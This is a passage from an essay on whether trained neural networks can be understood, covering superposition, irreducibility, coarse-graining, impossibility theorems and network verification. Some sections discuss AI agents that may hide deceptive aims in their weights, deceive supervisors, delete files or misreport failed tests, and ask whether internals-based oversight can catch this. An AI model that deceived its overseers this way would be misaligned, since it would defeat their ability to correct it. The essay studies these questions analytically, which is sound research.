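This fits Cammarata's findings about neurons, but it means that a researcher who understands every neuron still has trouble with the connections. The natural way to trace a circuit is to multiply the direction in which one neuron writes by the direction in which a later one reads. In a crowded stream, the product will often differ from zero only because the directions happen to overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights. Two features that never occur together in any text may be strongly connected in the weights, and someone who reads the weights as a program would mistake that connection for one of its instructions.

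Anthropic had already seen hints of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections between features went unused over millions of words. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to score each connection by how much it changes the output and whether that change improves the model's predictions. If researchers can reliably identify interference weights, they can delete them and read what is left. But identifying them requires running the model on text, so the result again depends on which texts researchers use.

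### Avoiding the tangle

Developers might also train networks that have less to untangle. OpenAI attempted this with its weight-sparse transformers of November 2025, which have unusually small circuits. In the most extreme models, about 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a feature over many others or take part in many unrelated computations. The researchers traced how one of these models closes a quotation in a computer program. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

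A weight-sparse transformer needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable ordinary one, so nobody will build a leading chatbot this way soon. It still shows that a network can do at least some language tasks without tangled internals.

Another approach keeps the ordinary network but takes apart its weights instead of its activations. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey of Goodfire, where Cammarata works, described one version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They write each layer's table of weights as a sum of many very simple tables. A second network estimates which of these tables the model needs for each input. The researchers then shrink the other tables by random amounts, and training adjusts the tables and the second network until the shrinking no longer changes the output.

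The loan classifier shows why the shrinking is a good test. For an applicant with a debt of 2, the heavy-debt neuron is at zero, so multiplying its connection to the score by a half, a tenth or zero doesn't change the decision. For an applicant with a debt of 5, the same change would raise the score. The connection is therefore a component needed for only some applicants.

The method found the mechanisms in small test networks where they were already known. Unlike with sparse autoencoders, the components have to add up to the original weights, which leaves no unexplained remainder of the sort Bushnaq complained about, and they describe what the network does instead of what its activations look like. Linsefors bases one of her arguments on VPD, a method of this kind from Goodfire. In a language model, VPD found fewer working components in the layers of neurons than there were neurons. If the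 neurons were in superposition, it should have found more components than neurons. The count may be too low, though, because the method might merge components that do different things or miss those that are rarely needed.

### Experiments that would decide it

In the audits so far, people hoping for a particular answer chose the neurons, texts and standards. A fairer audit would draw neurons at random from several models and have one team describe them based on how they respond to ordinary text. A second team would test the descriptions on near misses, such as a different kind of chemical reaction from the one described, and on strange inputs. Both teams would do the same for random directions and for networks with random weights. If the descriptions of neurons in the trained models hold up much better than the others, even on strange inputs, superposition is at most a minor obstacle to understanding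 individual neurons.

To test recursive generalization, researchers could save copies of a model throughout its training, then show people what a neuron responds to early on and ask which of several candidates it will respond to later. If networks pack concepts arbitrarily, people should do no better than chance. If Cammarata is right, they should often guess "diy" from "iy", and perhaps "do it yourself" from "diy".

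The connections between neurons need a separate test, because the residual stream could be unreadable even if the neurons are clean. Researchers would use the weights and the neurons' descriptions to predict how switching off one neuron will affect a later one in texts they have not used before. They would also rebuild a whole model from the parts they can describe, whether neurons, autoencoder features or components of the weights. They would report the loss of ability as Bushnaq did, in terms of the computing power needed to train an equally good model. The pessimists would have little evidence left if a rebuilt model matched one trained with half the original's computing power, but a strong case if rebuilt models only ever matched those trained with a hundredth of it, even with larger dictionaries and better tools.

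## If a network's behaviour can only be found by running it, is understanding ruled out?

Even if researchers could describe what every neuron in a network does and how each one affects the others, they might still have to run the network to find out what it will do with a new input. In that case, they would not yet understand the network by the standard that Gao and Ganguli borrowed from Feynman. Some people argue that capable networks are bound to be like this, drawing on the study of much simpler programs.

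### Shortcuts and their absence

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that changes step by step. Each cell's new colour depends on its own old colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule sets the new colour for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Suppose we start with a single black cell and write each new row under the last. We could colour row 1,000 by filling in all the rows above it, which contain about a million cells. But the pattern is Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it, with odd numbers in black and even ones in white. Counting from zero, entry k of row n is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k is matched by a 1 in the same place in the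 binary form of n. We can therefore colour any entry in row 1,000 by comparing only ten digits. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 40 is 101000, so entry 40 is black. Entry 41 is white because 41 is 101001 in binary, which ends in 1, while the binary form of 1,000 ends in 0.

Rule 30 updates a row of black and white cells step by step. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. Starting from one black cell, the column down the middle looks random, and nobody has found a shortcut for computing its later cells. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if its outcome can't be found with substantially less computation than the process itself uses. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions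 about the middle column. One is whether computing the nth cell always takes at least about n steps of work.

Wolfram strongly suspects that it does, but points out that it is very hard to prove that no faster method exists. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from an amateur project on the problem. A rule with a shortcut can differ only slightly from one with no known shortcut. If p, q and r are the old colours from left to right, with 1 for black, Rule 30 makes the new colour the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the term qr it would be Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory.

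Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, shows how to translate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a starting row from which Rule 110 carries out the machine's computation. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that this takes only polynomially longer than the original computation, and that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. This means that if many processors working in parallel could always make the prediction almost at once, they could do the same for every problem that one computer can solve in polynomial time, which few computer scientists believe is possible. Together with a classic theorem about running times, these results also imply that no formula as fast as Rule 90's can work for every starting row of Rule 110.

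Such theorems concern the hardest starting rows and leave room for moderate shortcuts, so *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) overstates them when it takes them to mean that one has to simulate every step in order. There is proof that some starting rows of Rule 110 have no drastic shortcut, but the lack of one for Rule 30 is only a conjecture, supported by decades of failed attempts to find a shortcut.

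### Does training select irreducible processes?

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), Wolfram applies the idea to trained networks. Much of the evidence comes from rule arrays, cellular automata in which each cell can follow either of two rules at each step. In one experiment, Wolfram wanted an array whose pattern would die out after exactly 50 steps. A simple training procedure switched one randomly chosen position at a time to the other rule and kept each change unless it made the result worse. This worked, but Wolfram could find no recognisable mechanism in most of the resulting arrays. A person can solve the problem by using the second rule at one well-chosen position, but the procedure usually missed that solution.

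Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated processes that happen to give the right results, rather than building mechanisms. This is like building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. We can trace every step of such a process, but we shouldn't expect a "global human-level explanation" of it. Wolfram also thinks developers face a trade-off, because a network people could understand would lack irreducible computation and therefore much of its power.

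The arrays show that trial and error can find solutions with no readable mechanism, but they are much weaker evidence about how often trained networks are like this. The task of surviving for 50 steps has no general rule to learn, whereas a network trained on some sums modulo 113 is useful only if it can do the others. Wolfram also trained arrays to compute a simple function and saw no mechanism there either, but judging by eye is risky. The networks that multiply modulo a prime looked unreadable until somebody put the numbers in a different order. Wolfram writes that training uses "what we can expect to be computationally irreducible processes". This is a conjecture about real networks, and it is false for at least one of them. We can predict the modular addition network's answer by adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if necessary, which takes far fewer steps than the network does.

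One of Wolfram's results also counts against the conclusion. Wolfram tried to train a neural network to predict Rule 30's middle column and failed, and the later essay accepts that machine learning will typically fail at irreducible tasks. If so, the tasks that networks do learn probably have shortcuts, and a trained network is one of them. The network may still do the task in a very messy way, but that is the problem of complexity again.

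The policy writer Dean Ball draws on Wolfram's essay in *On AI "Black Boxes"*. Ball calls neural networks emergent orders, systems that become organised without a designer, and holds that such systems are almost always inscrutable. Markets, brains and crystals are other examples. But crystals are among the easiest things in nature to describe, because one small arrangement of atoms repeats throughout. The lack of a designer therefore can't be what makes a system irreducible. Ball's practical conclusion is more moderate: engineers will probably make networks fairly predictable, perhaps even very predictable, but maybe never perfectly so, and laws that demand perfect explanations will age badly. That advice is sensible even if networks turn out to offer many ways to predict their behaviour without running them.

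### One pass through a network

Irreducibility matters most for processes that run for a long time. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because they can calculate the orbits without waiting for them to happen. A single pass through a language model is short. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights has a fixed number of layers and needs roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications for each word-piece, which a modern chip can do in a fraction of a second. If there is no quicker way to find out what the model does with a given sentence, we can just run it.

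The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass through a transformer, with realistic limits on the precision of its numbers, can compute only what a circuit with a fixed number of layers can. If most computer scientists are right about the limits of parallel computing, one pass therefore can't follow Rule 110 for an arbitrary number of steps. Chatbots get round this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, with a new pass for each word-piece. A model that writes 10,000 word-pieces before it answers makes 10,000 passes in sequence, and there may be no faster way to learn its answer. This supports Wolfram's idea, though running the model still takes only minutes.

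Running a network shows what it does on one input at a time. People also want to know whether any input would make a model help with a crime, and there are far too many inputs to try. But this difficulty doesn't come from irreducibility, which is about how much computation it takes to follow a single input. Even when a process is quick to run, searching its inputs can be very hard. Wolfram notes, for example, that in some automata, working out which starting row leads to a given result is an NP-complete problem.

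Irreducibility also doesn't rule out explaining a result after the event. Most people need some time to find the factors of 8,051, but anyone who sees 83 × 97 knows why the number isn't prime. *The limits to prediction in ecological systems* (Beckage et al., 2011) argues that many ecosystems are computationally irreducible, so nobody can say in advance how an invasive species will affect one, but that people can often readily explain what happened once they have examined the chain of interactions. This isn't always possible. The only known explanation for the colour of a cell far down Rule 30's middle column is the whole calculation above it. Researchers have to establish case by case whether a network's answer has a short explanation, as CLIP's mistake about the apple did.

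### An agent in a changing world

The argument is stronger for an AI agent that works for weeks in a changing environment, for instance by managing a company's servers. The agent's actions change its surroundings, which then supply its next inputs. Some writers on AI safety think this process will be irreducible, and that the most efficient way to predict such an agent is to run it in the environment where it will work. If they are right, studying its weights offers no shortcut. Developers also can't test the agent in every environment beforehand. For example, they couldn't set up a world in which it had already broken the encryption that protects banks.

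These writers compare deceptive aims in an AI system to the sex drive in animals. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it gave animals a desire for sex, which usually led to descendants until people invented contraception. Scientists learned this almost entirely from behaviour. They can read the whole genome but still know little about which genes produce the desire. If an agent's aims are spread as finely over its weights as this desire seems to be over the genome, researchers may not find them there in time. These writers also cite the Human Brain Project, an expensive attempt to simulate a brain, as a warning.

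Much of this is true of agents that everyone understands. Nobody can say what a one-line program that buys a share whenever its price falls by 5 per cent in a day will own next year, because that depends on the market. But we do know what it will do if a price falls by 6 per cent in a day. Understanding an agent mostly means knowing what it would do under given conditions. People concerned about safety especially want to know whether an agent would deceive its supervisors if it could get away with it, whatever else happens in the world.

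Nobody can test every environment, and this also counts at least as much against testing as against looking inside the network. We can't predict what an agent will do in a new environment just from its good behaviour in a hundred others. Knowing the mechanism sometimes does let us predict behaviour in new cases, as it did with CLIP's mistakes about labels. The comparison with genes is a better argument, but it is a guess about where the information in a network lies.

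### Automata seen from further away

Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules by coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with a simpler one that tracks only some of the detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether this would also work for irreducible automata. They divided an automaton's row into blocks of N cells and tried to replace each block with a single cell of another automaton. For every possible starting row, running the original for N steps and then simplifying the result had to give exactly the same row as simplifying first and then running the new automaton for one step.

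Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. A cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The second condition never produces more than two black cells side by side, so a run of three can appear only beneath a run of five. Solid black regions therefore lose one cell at each end at every step, and no new ones form. If there are three black cells in a row after 1,000 steps, there must have been 2,003 in a row above them at the start. If we group the cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only when all three cells are, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black too. We learn nothing about the smaller specks, but the result holds for every starting row, and we can find it without running any of them.

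Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 they failed with were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these with left and right exchanged, black and white exchanged, or both. They succeeded with Rule 110, which they considered the only elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible. They concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of how complicated a physical system is.

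The success with Rule 110 is less impressive than it sounds. Under this rule, the sequence white, black, white, black, white can occur only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld counted that sequence as black and every other block of five as white, so the coarse picture is entirely white after one step. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they admitted that this was trivial and gave a better example. They reduced a 14-colour automaton that can imitate every other automaton to one with four colours in which nothing ever changes. The simpler automaton correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original and leaves out everything else. But to get this result, they had to choose some entries of the original rule that its inventors had left open.

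They also presented numerical evidence that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. Much of that evidence again concerns sequences that never appear. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, replaced the original search with a much faster one. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to sort blocks of seven cells into black and white, and their program could handle all of them on a laptop. With blocks of up to four cells, 54 rules could not be reduced to another elementary rule. With blocks of up to seven, only 20 could not, including the original 16. Nobody knew whether those 16 have a coarse-graining at some larger size. Rule 30, the best-known candidate for irreducibility, is one of them.

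### How much can a coarse description predict?

Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system has "pockets of computational reducibility", in which people can find laws, but doubts whether the pockets in a neural network will have anything to do with what people want to know. The safety writers reply similarly that in biology and the social sciences, simple models usually predict only the direction of an effect. A model of elections may predict that more people vote in a national crisis, but not how many more.

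These writers allow a few exceptions, such as R. A. Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who tend to have sons get more grandchildren, and the numbers even out. The prediction is precise, but it covers only one trait among a great many. The writers would rather make AI safe by simple means that don't require detailed understanding, such as limiting what an agent can do.

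Probably no coarse description will answer every question about a capable agent, but one prediction can be enough if it answers the question that matters. Someone playing against a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can be almost certain that it will win. Researchers who study networks also have an advantage over ecologists, because they can measure every activation and repeat any experiment. Cellular automata show that a process whose details can only be found by running it can still obey exact laws on a larger scale, but they don't show that a network's honesty or obedience follows such laws.

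### Does every coincidence have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, hopes that the opposite of Wolfram's view is true. It conjectures that any structure that affects a network's average behaviour has an explanation, and that one can use the explanation to estimate the average at least as well as by running the network on random inputs.

For example, suppose the loan classifier's applicants have incomes and debts that are independent of each other and evenly spread between 0 and $100,000. We could estimate the share who get a loan by running the classifier on 10,000 random applicants. The error would typically be about 0.4 percentage points, and reducing it to a tenth of that would take a hundred times as many runs. We could also calculate the share from the formulas, without running the classifier. Applicants with debts up to $30,000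 need an income at least $20,000 higher than their debt, and those with larger debts need an income of at least three times their debt minus $40,000. The region that meets these conditions is 71/300 of the total area, so 23.7 per cent of applicants get a loan. The difference between the two methods is even greater for a failure that occurs once in a trillion inputs, because random runs would almost certainly never find it.

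The conjecture grew out of a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed in 2023 that there is a reason for every outrageous coincidence in mathematics. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) extends this to claim that every mathematical expression has an adequate explanation, which can be looser than a proof. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a doctoral thesis by Eric Neyman, applies the idea to circuits, so that any surprising behaviour in a circuit should have a short explanation. Both works treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

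This approach is useful even for Rule 30. Nobody knows of any structure in its middle column, so we presume that half the cells are black. Among the first billion cells, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black ones, or 50.0025 per cent. We can therefore estimate the average very accurately without running the rule, even though we can't predict individual cells that way.

In 2025, the Center stated a precise version for reversible circuits, simple programs that turn 3n bits into 3n other bits without losing information. Of the inputs that end in n zeros, a random circuit should turn about 2ⁿ into outputs that also end in n zeros. For n = 10 that is 1,024, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. The Center conjectured that whenever a circuit has no such inputs, there is a reasonably short explanation that a computer can check quickly. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, but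 the checking program must reject every supposed explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits. Nobody has proved the conjecture.

Wolfram's rule arrays don't refute it, because they are not outrageous coincidences. If one array in a thousand happened to survive for exactly 50 steps, anyone who tried several thousand would probably find one, and its success would need no further explanation. Trial and error can't explain why the modular addition network succeeded on questions outside its training set. Training selected it only for its answers to the training questions, and a guess is right only once in 113 times, so there had to be another reason, which Nanda and colleagues found.

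We can call a network's behaviour a coincidence only if we know what a network without any structure would do. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) works this out for very wide networks with random weights. With suitable settings, their outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when each neuron applies a nonlinear function that averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The usual function, max(0, x), averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only with that average subtracted. Such networks could replace random circuits in the conjecture, which would bring it closer to the networks that people use.

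Real networks have been much harder to explain. In early 2026, the Center released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. Its researchers thought they more or less fully understood one with 32 weights, but they had not managed to explain one with 432, despite a lot of work. The larger network picks out the second-largest of ten numbers and is right about 95 per cent of the time. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Center estimated how often small language models would produce very unlikely words. Extrapolating from the models' internal scores worked better than random sampling, but searching for inputs that led to the unlikely word worked better still.

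The conjecture could also be true without helping anyone understand a network. If it is true, an explanation exists, but people may be unable to find it, and it may be about as long as the network and readable only by a machine. A computer could still use such an explanation to estimate how often a model will do something dangerous. The estimate would depend on an assumption about which inputs are likely, and that assumption is hard to get right for an agent that changes its surroundings.

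### Tests for networks and for agents

A contest could test how far the Center's approach works. One team would get a network's weights, another could only run the network on random inputs, and both would have the same amount of computing power. They would estimate averages and the frequency of rare outputs for a series of trained networks, from a few hundred weights up to many millions. If the first team's estimates were as accurate as the second's at every size, the lack of shortcuts for single inputs would matter little. If they were less accurate from a few hundred weights up, and years of work didn't change that, Wolfram's account of training would be much more plausible, though someone might still find a better method. A proof that some circuit has an outrageous property with no short explanation would be more conclusive, since it would refute the conjecture as stated. We would learn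 little about networks from a proof that Rule 30 has no shortcut, because Rule 30 is not a product of training.

For agents, the organisers would have to choose coarse questions in advance, such as whether the agent will ask before it deletes files or report a test that it has failed. One team would see only records of the agent's past behaviour, and another would also have its weights and activations. Both would predict what the agent does in environments that aren't in the records. If access to the internals didn't help, or helped only in environments similar to the recorded ones, the safety writers would be right about agents for practical purposes. If the second team did better even in very strange environments, the agent's internals would contain usable information about its future behaviour, even if its exact path couldn't be predicted.

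## What do the mathematical impossibility results prove?

Every argument so far has depended on a claim about what trained networks are like. Mathematicians have also proved that no computer can answer certain questions about programs, and computer scientists have good reason to think that other questions would take any computer far too long. If these results applied to the networks people use, they would limit every tool for studying them, including other AI systems.

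### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

Suppose we had a detector that could tell whether any given program ever prints the recipe for a certain poison. To find out whether a program P stops, we would write a second program that runs P, discards whatever P prints, and then prints the recipe. The detector would flag the second program if and only if P stops, so we would have solved the problem Turing proved unsolvable.

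Any question about the outputs of a language model with fixed weights and a limit on input length is decidable. The model has finitely many possible inputs and stops after a fixed number of layers on each one, so we could answer the question by running the model on every input. The same method would work for every network of this kind, although no physical computer could work through all the inputs. People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as proof that nobody can establish whether a network is safe, but the theorem is about arbitrary programs and doesn't apply to these models.

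*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that can only run the model must try every input in the worst case, because any input it skips might be the exception. This limit doesn't apply to someone who can read the weights, which is how we showed that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal.

A question about a network can be decidable even when the network has infinitely many possible inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) covers networks that take any real numbers as inputs. If the neurons replace negative values with zero, as in the loan classifier, an algorithm can answer any question about the network that can be stated using sums and comparisons. Recurrent networks feed their activations back into themselves for as long as the input lasts, and no algorithm can determine for every such network whether it accepts at least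 one input. But this result depends on exact arithmetic, in which a single activation can store an unlimited number of digits. Real chips round each activation to a few dozen bits at most.

### Agents with unlimited memory

Undecidability applies again if a network can write and reread an unlimited number of notes. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans showed that a Google language model with unchanged weights could imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, when connected to an external memory. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell, for every possible initial memory, whether such an agent will ever delete a particular file.

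This limit is real but narrow. Every actual disk is finite, though so large that this hardly helps in practice. More usefully, if we know what inputs an agent will get, we can always find out whether it will delete the file within its first 10,000 steps. The theorem also doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents, and programmers have proved things about particular programs despite it. For example, if the software around an agent rejects every command to delete a file, we know that the agent won't delete one that way, whatever is in its memory.

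Undecidability is also a poor guide to whether people can explain something. For example, suppose a program tries positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n above 2, and stops if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A student in 1980 could have understood every line and explained what the program was doing at any moment. But nobody could prove that it would run forever until Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994.

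### Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem

In 2006, the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth published a theorem that bears more directly on understanding. Charlesworth asked whether people could understand software with full human-level intelligence, if it existed. The theorem implies that no agent, human or artificial, can comprehend itself in the strict sense of deducing with mathematical rigour where its own problem-solving is correct and where it isn't. This holds even for agents that sometimes make mistakes.

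A similar difficulty arises when we ask someone, "Will you answer no to this question?" and insist on a yes or a no, because either answer is wrong. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rest on a related kind of self-reference.

The theorem doesn't rule out understanding an image classifier, which is far less capable than the people who study it, or that one agent might comprehend a different, weaker one. It also concerns deduction, whereas researchers mostly learn about networks from experiments, as biologists do about cells. Nanda and colleagues didn't need to prove anything about their own reasoning to explain how a network does modular addition. Charlesworth's result would matter most to someone who wanted a mathematical guarantee that a system as intelligent as humanity is always right.

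### Searching for a circuit

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check any proposed solution, where "quickly" means in a time that grows like some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody knows a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

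Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask which questions about circuits are hard in this sense. They study multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of ordinary layers of neurons, and define a circuit as any subset of the neurons. A circuit C is sufficient for an input x if deleting all the other neurons leaves the output unchanged, so that C(x) = M(x), where M is the whole network. The problem is to find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons, or to report that there isn't one.

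The local version of the problem concerns one known input, and the global version concerns all possible inputs. In the loan classifier, the surplus neuron is sufficient by itself for an applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 2, because the heavy-debt neuron is at zero anyway. It isn't sufficient for an applicant with the same income and a debt of 5, because without the heavy-debt neuron the score would be 3 and the bank would lend. So the surplus neuron is a sufficient circuit locally, for the first applicant, but not globally.

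The local problem is NP-complete. One run is enough to check a proposed circuit, but a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets to choose from. The global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and probably harder, because even checking one proposed circuit means ruling out every input on which it might fail. The search would remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP-complete problem in one step.

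Adolfi and colleagues classify many other questions in the same way:

| What to find | For known inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few neurons that transfer one input's output to others when someone copies their activations across | NP-complete | NP-hard |
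| A few neurons that overlap every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another | Quick | Open |
| A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Quick | Open |

Adolfi and colleagues prove that no method can find sufficient circuits in time that grows only modestly with everything except the number of layers, even if the time may grow exponentially with that number. Such a method would have made the problem easy for shallow networks. The proof relies on a standard assumption similar to the belief that NP-hard problems have no quick solution. Limiting the number of inputs and outputs or the size of the weights doesn't help either.

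Looking only for very small circuits doesn't make the search easy either. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons from a thousand, and the number rises steeply for larger circuits. The proof gives us little hope of finding a method whose running time avoids this kind of growth.

Even if we accept an approximate answer, no quick method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or one as close to the smallest in percentage terms as we like. Allowing the method to make random choices, or to fail in a small number of cases, doesn't help. These results don't rule out a quick method that always finds a circuit at most, say, ten times the minimum size, which might be good enough for many purposes.

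### What researchers can find quickly

A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron that we know is necessary. To find one, we put the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. The output is right with none removed, and we can assume it is wrong with all of them removed. So at some point removing one more neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one, and we can find such a point by binary search.

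With eight neurons, for example, we might find that the output is still right after removing the first four, wrong after removing the first six, and right after removing the first five. Neurons 6, 7 and 8 are then sufficient, and the circuit breaks if we remove neuron 6. This search takes three checks, and the same search over the roughly 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would take 19.

However, we know nothing about neurons 7 and 8, either of which might be superfluous. A quasi-minimal circuit could include most of the network. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that quasi-minimality explains why interpretability researchers often find circuits that work on the inputs they tried and contain some parts that matter, but fail on other inputs. Popular search methods remove one component after another as long as the behaviour hardly changes. These methods run quickly, so they are unlikely to find the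 smallest circuits, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones.

Faster methods are still useful. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that uses statistics to infer connections between neurons. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient circuit.

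Other questions are easy to answer without changing them. We can quickly list the neurons that are active for every picture of a dog in one collection and for none of the pictures in another. We can also check whether a behaviour persists no matter which neurons we remove from a chosen group, as long as the group is small.

### What the proofs assume

The most important assumption is that a method has to work for every possible network. A problem is NP-hard if some of its instances are hard, and the proofs construct such instances by translating other hard problems into network weights. Training might never produce networks like these. Adolfi and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that nobody yet knows enough about trained networks to make a more favourable one. That is a good reason to study the worst case, but it isn't evidence that trained networks are among the worst cases.

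They also consider whether real networks have a helpful internal structure, and say the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. But those methods might do badly for other reasons. The methods may search for the wrong parts, for example, or a network may contain many sufficient circuits, with no reason to expect different methods to agree on one. Méloux and colleagues found 85 such circuits in a network that computes XOR.

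The restriction to multi-layer perceptrons limits these results less than the choice of single neurons as units does. Transformers contain layers of the same kind, so a fast general method for finding circuits of neurons in transformers would have to handle those layers too. Researchers who use features or whole layers as their units face a different search problem, which might be easier or harder.

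A researcher may not need to find the smallest circuit, or list any neurons, to understand a network. Nanda and colleagues explained how a network does modular addition by recognising the trigonometry in its weights and testing their guess. The hardness results don't establish how often people or AI systems can make good guesses.

### The case of network verification

Verification means trying to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given set. Researchers have worked on it for much longer than on the complexity of circuits, so it is a good test of whether worst-case hardness makes a task impossible in practice.

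Bollig gives an example of a network with three neurons and weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and remarks that it isn't clear what it computes. It turns 3 and 2 into 3.049, and 4 and 9 into 9.026, so perhaps it roughly picks out the larger of two numbers, a and b. If both are between 0 and 10, the first neuron is always active and each of the other two is either active or at zero. Only three combinations occur, and in each one the output is a simple sum:

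- if a is at most b, the output is 0.9972b − 0.0048a + 0.07;
- if a is larger than b, but b is at least 0.0885 times a, it is 0.9943a − 0.0019b + 0.07;
- if b is smaller than that, it is 1.0783a − 0.9511b + 0.07.

In the first two cases, the output is never more than 0.07 away from the larger number. In the third, it can be off by as much as 0.85. For example, the network outputs 10.85 when given 10 and 0. The proof covers infinitely many inputs and reveals an error that did not show up in the two sample values.

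Every additional neuron can double the number of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verification is NP-complete for networks with neurons of this kind. Earlier special-purpose tools could verify only very small networks, such as ones with a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. But the paper's new method proved properties of 45 networks with 300 neurons each, which together formed a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. One property was that the network always outputs "no conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Although 300 neurons allow up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, the method could ignore most of the neurons because their state didn't affect whether the property held.

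Later verifiers calculate limits on what each layer can produce and split the problem into cases only when the limits are too loose. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows why the method of calculating these limits matters. Suppose that x and y lie between −1 and 1, and that one layer computes x + y and x − y. Each result lies between −2 and 2, so a verifier that treats the two results as independent calculates that their sum lies between −4 and 4. A verifier that tracks how they depend on x and y calculates that the sum is 2x, which lies between −2 and 2. In a deep network, the looser limits can quickly become useless.

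The original tests on the aircraft networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2025 verification competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks with a limit of about two minutes for each, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on some of the other networks, where "settled" means that it either proved the property or found a counterexample:

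| Networks | Weights | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Networks built from logical formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |

The networks in the last row encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, in much the same way as the hardness proof does. Three tools solved all of them. The formulas were random and had at most 100 variables, which is well within the reach of modern methods. An NP-hardness proof describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, but doesn't establish the size at which a problem becomes impractical.

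The table also shows that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet the tool failed on more than a third of the questions about them. Some of the questions about VGG16 concerned changes to a single pixel, while the organisers of the transformer test had removed the easiest questions.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In one set of 50 questions, every property was false by construction, but one tool marked 12 of them as proved and another tool marked 18.

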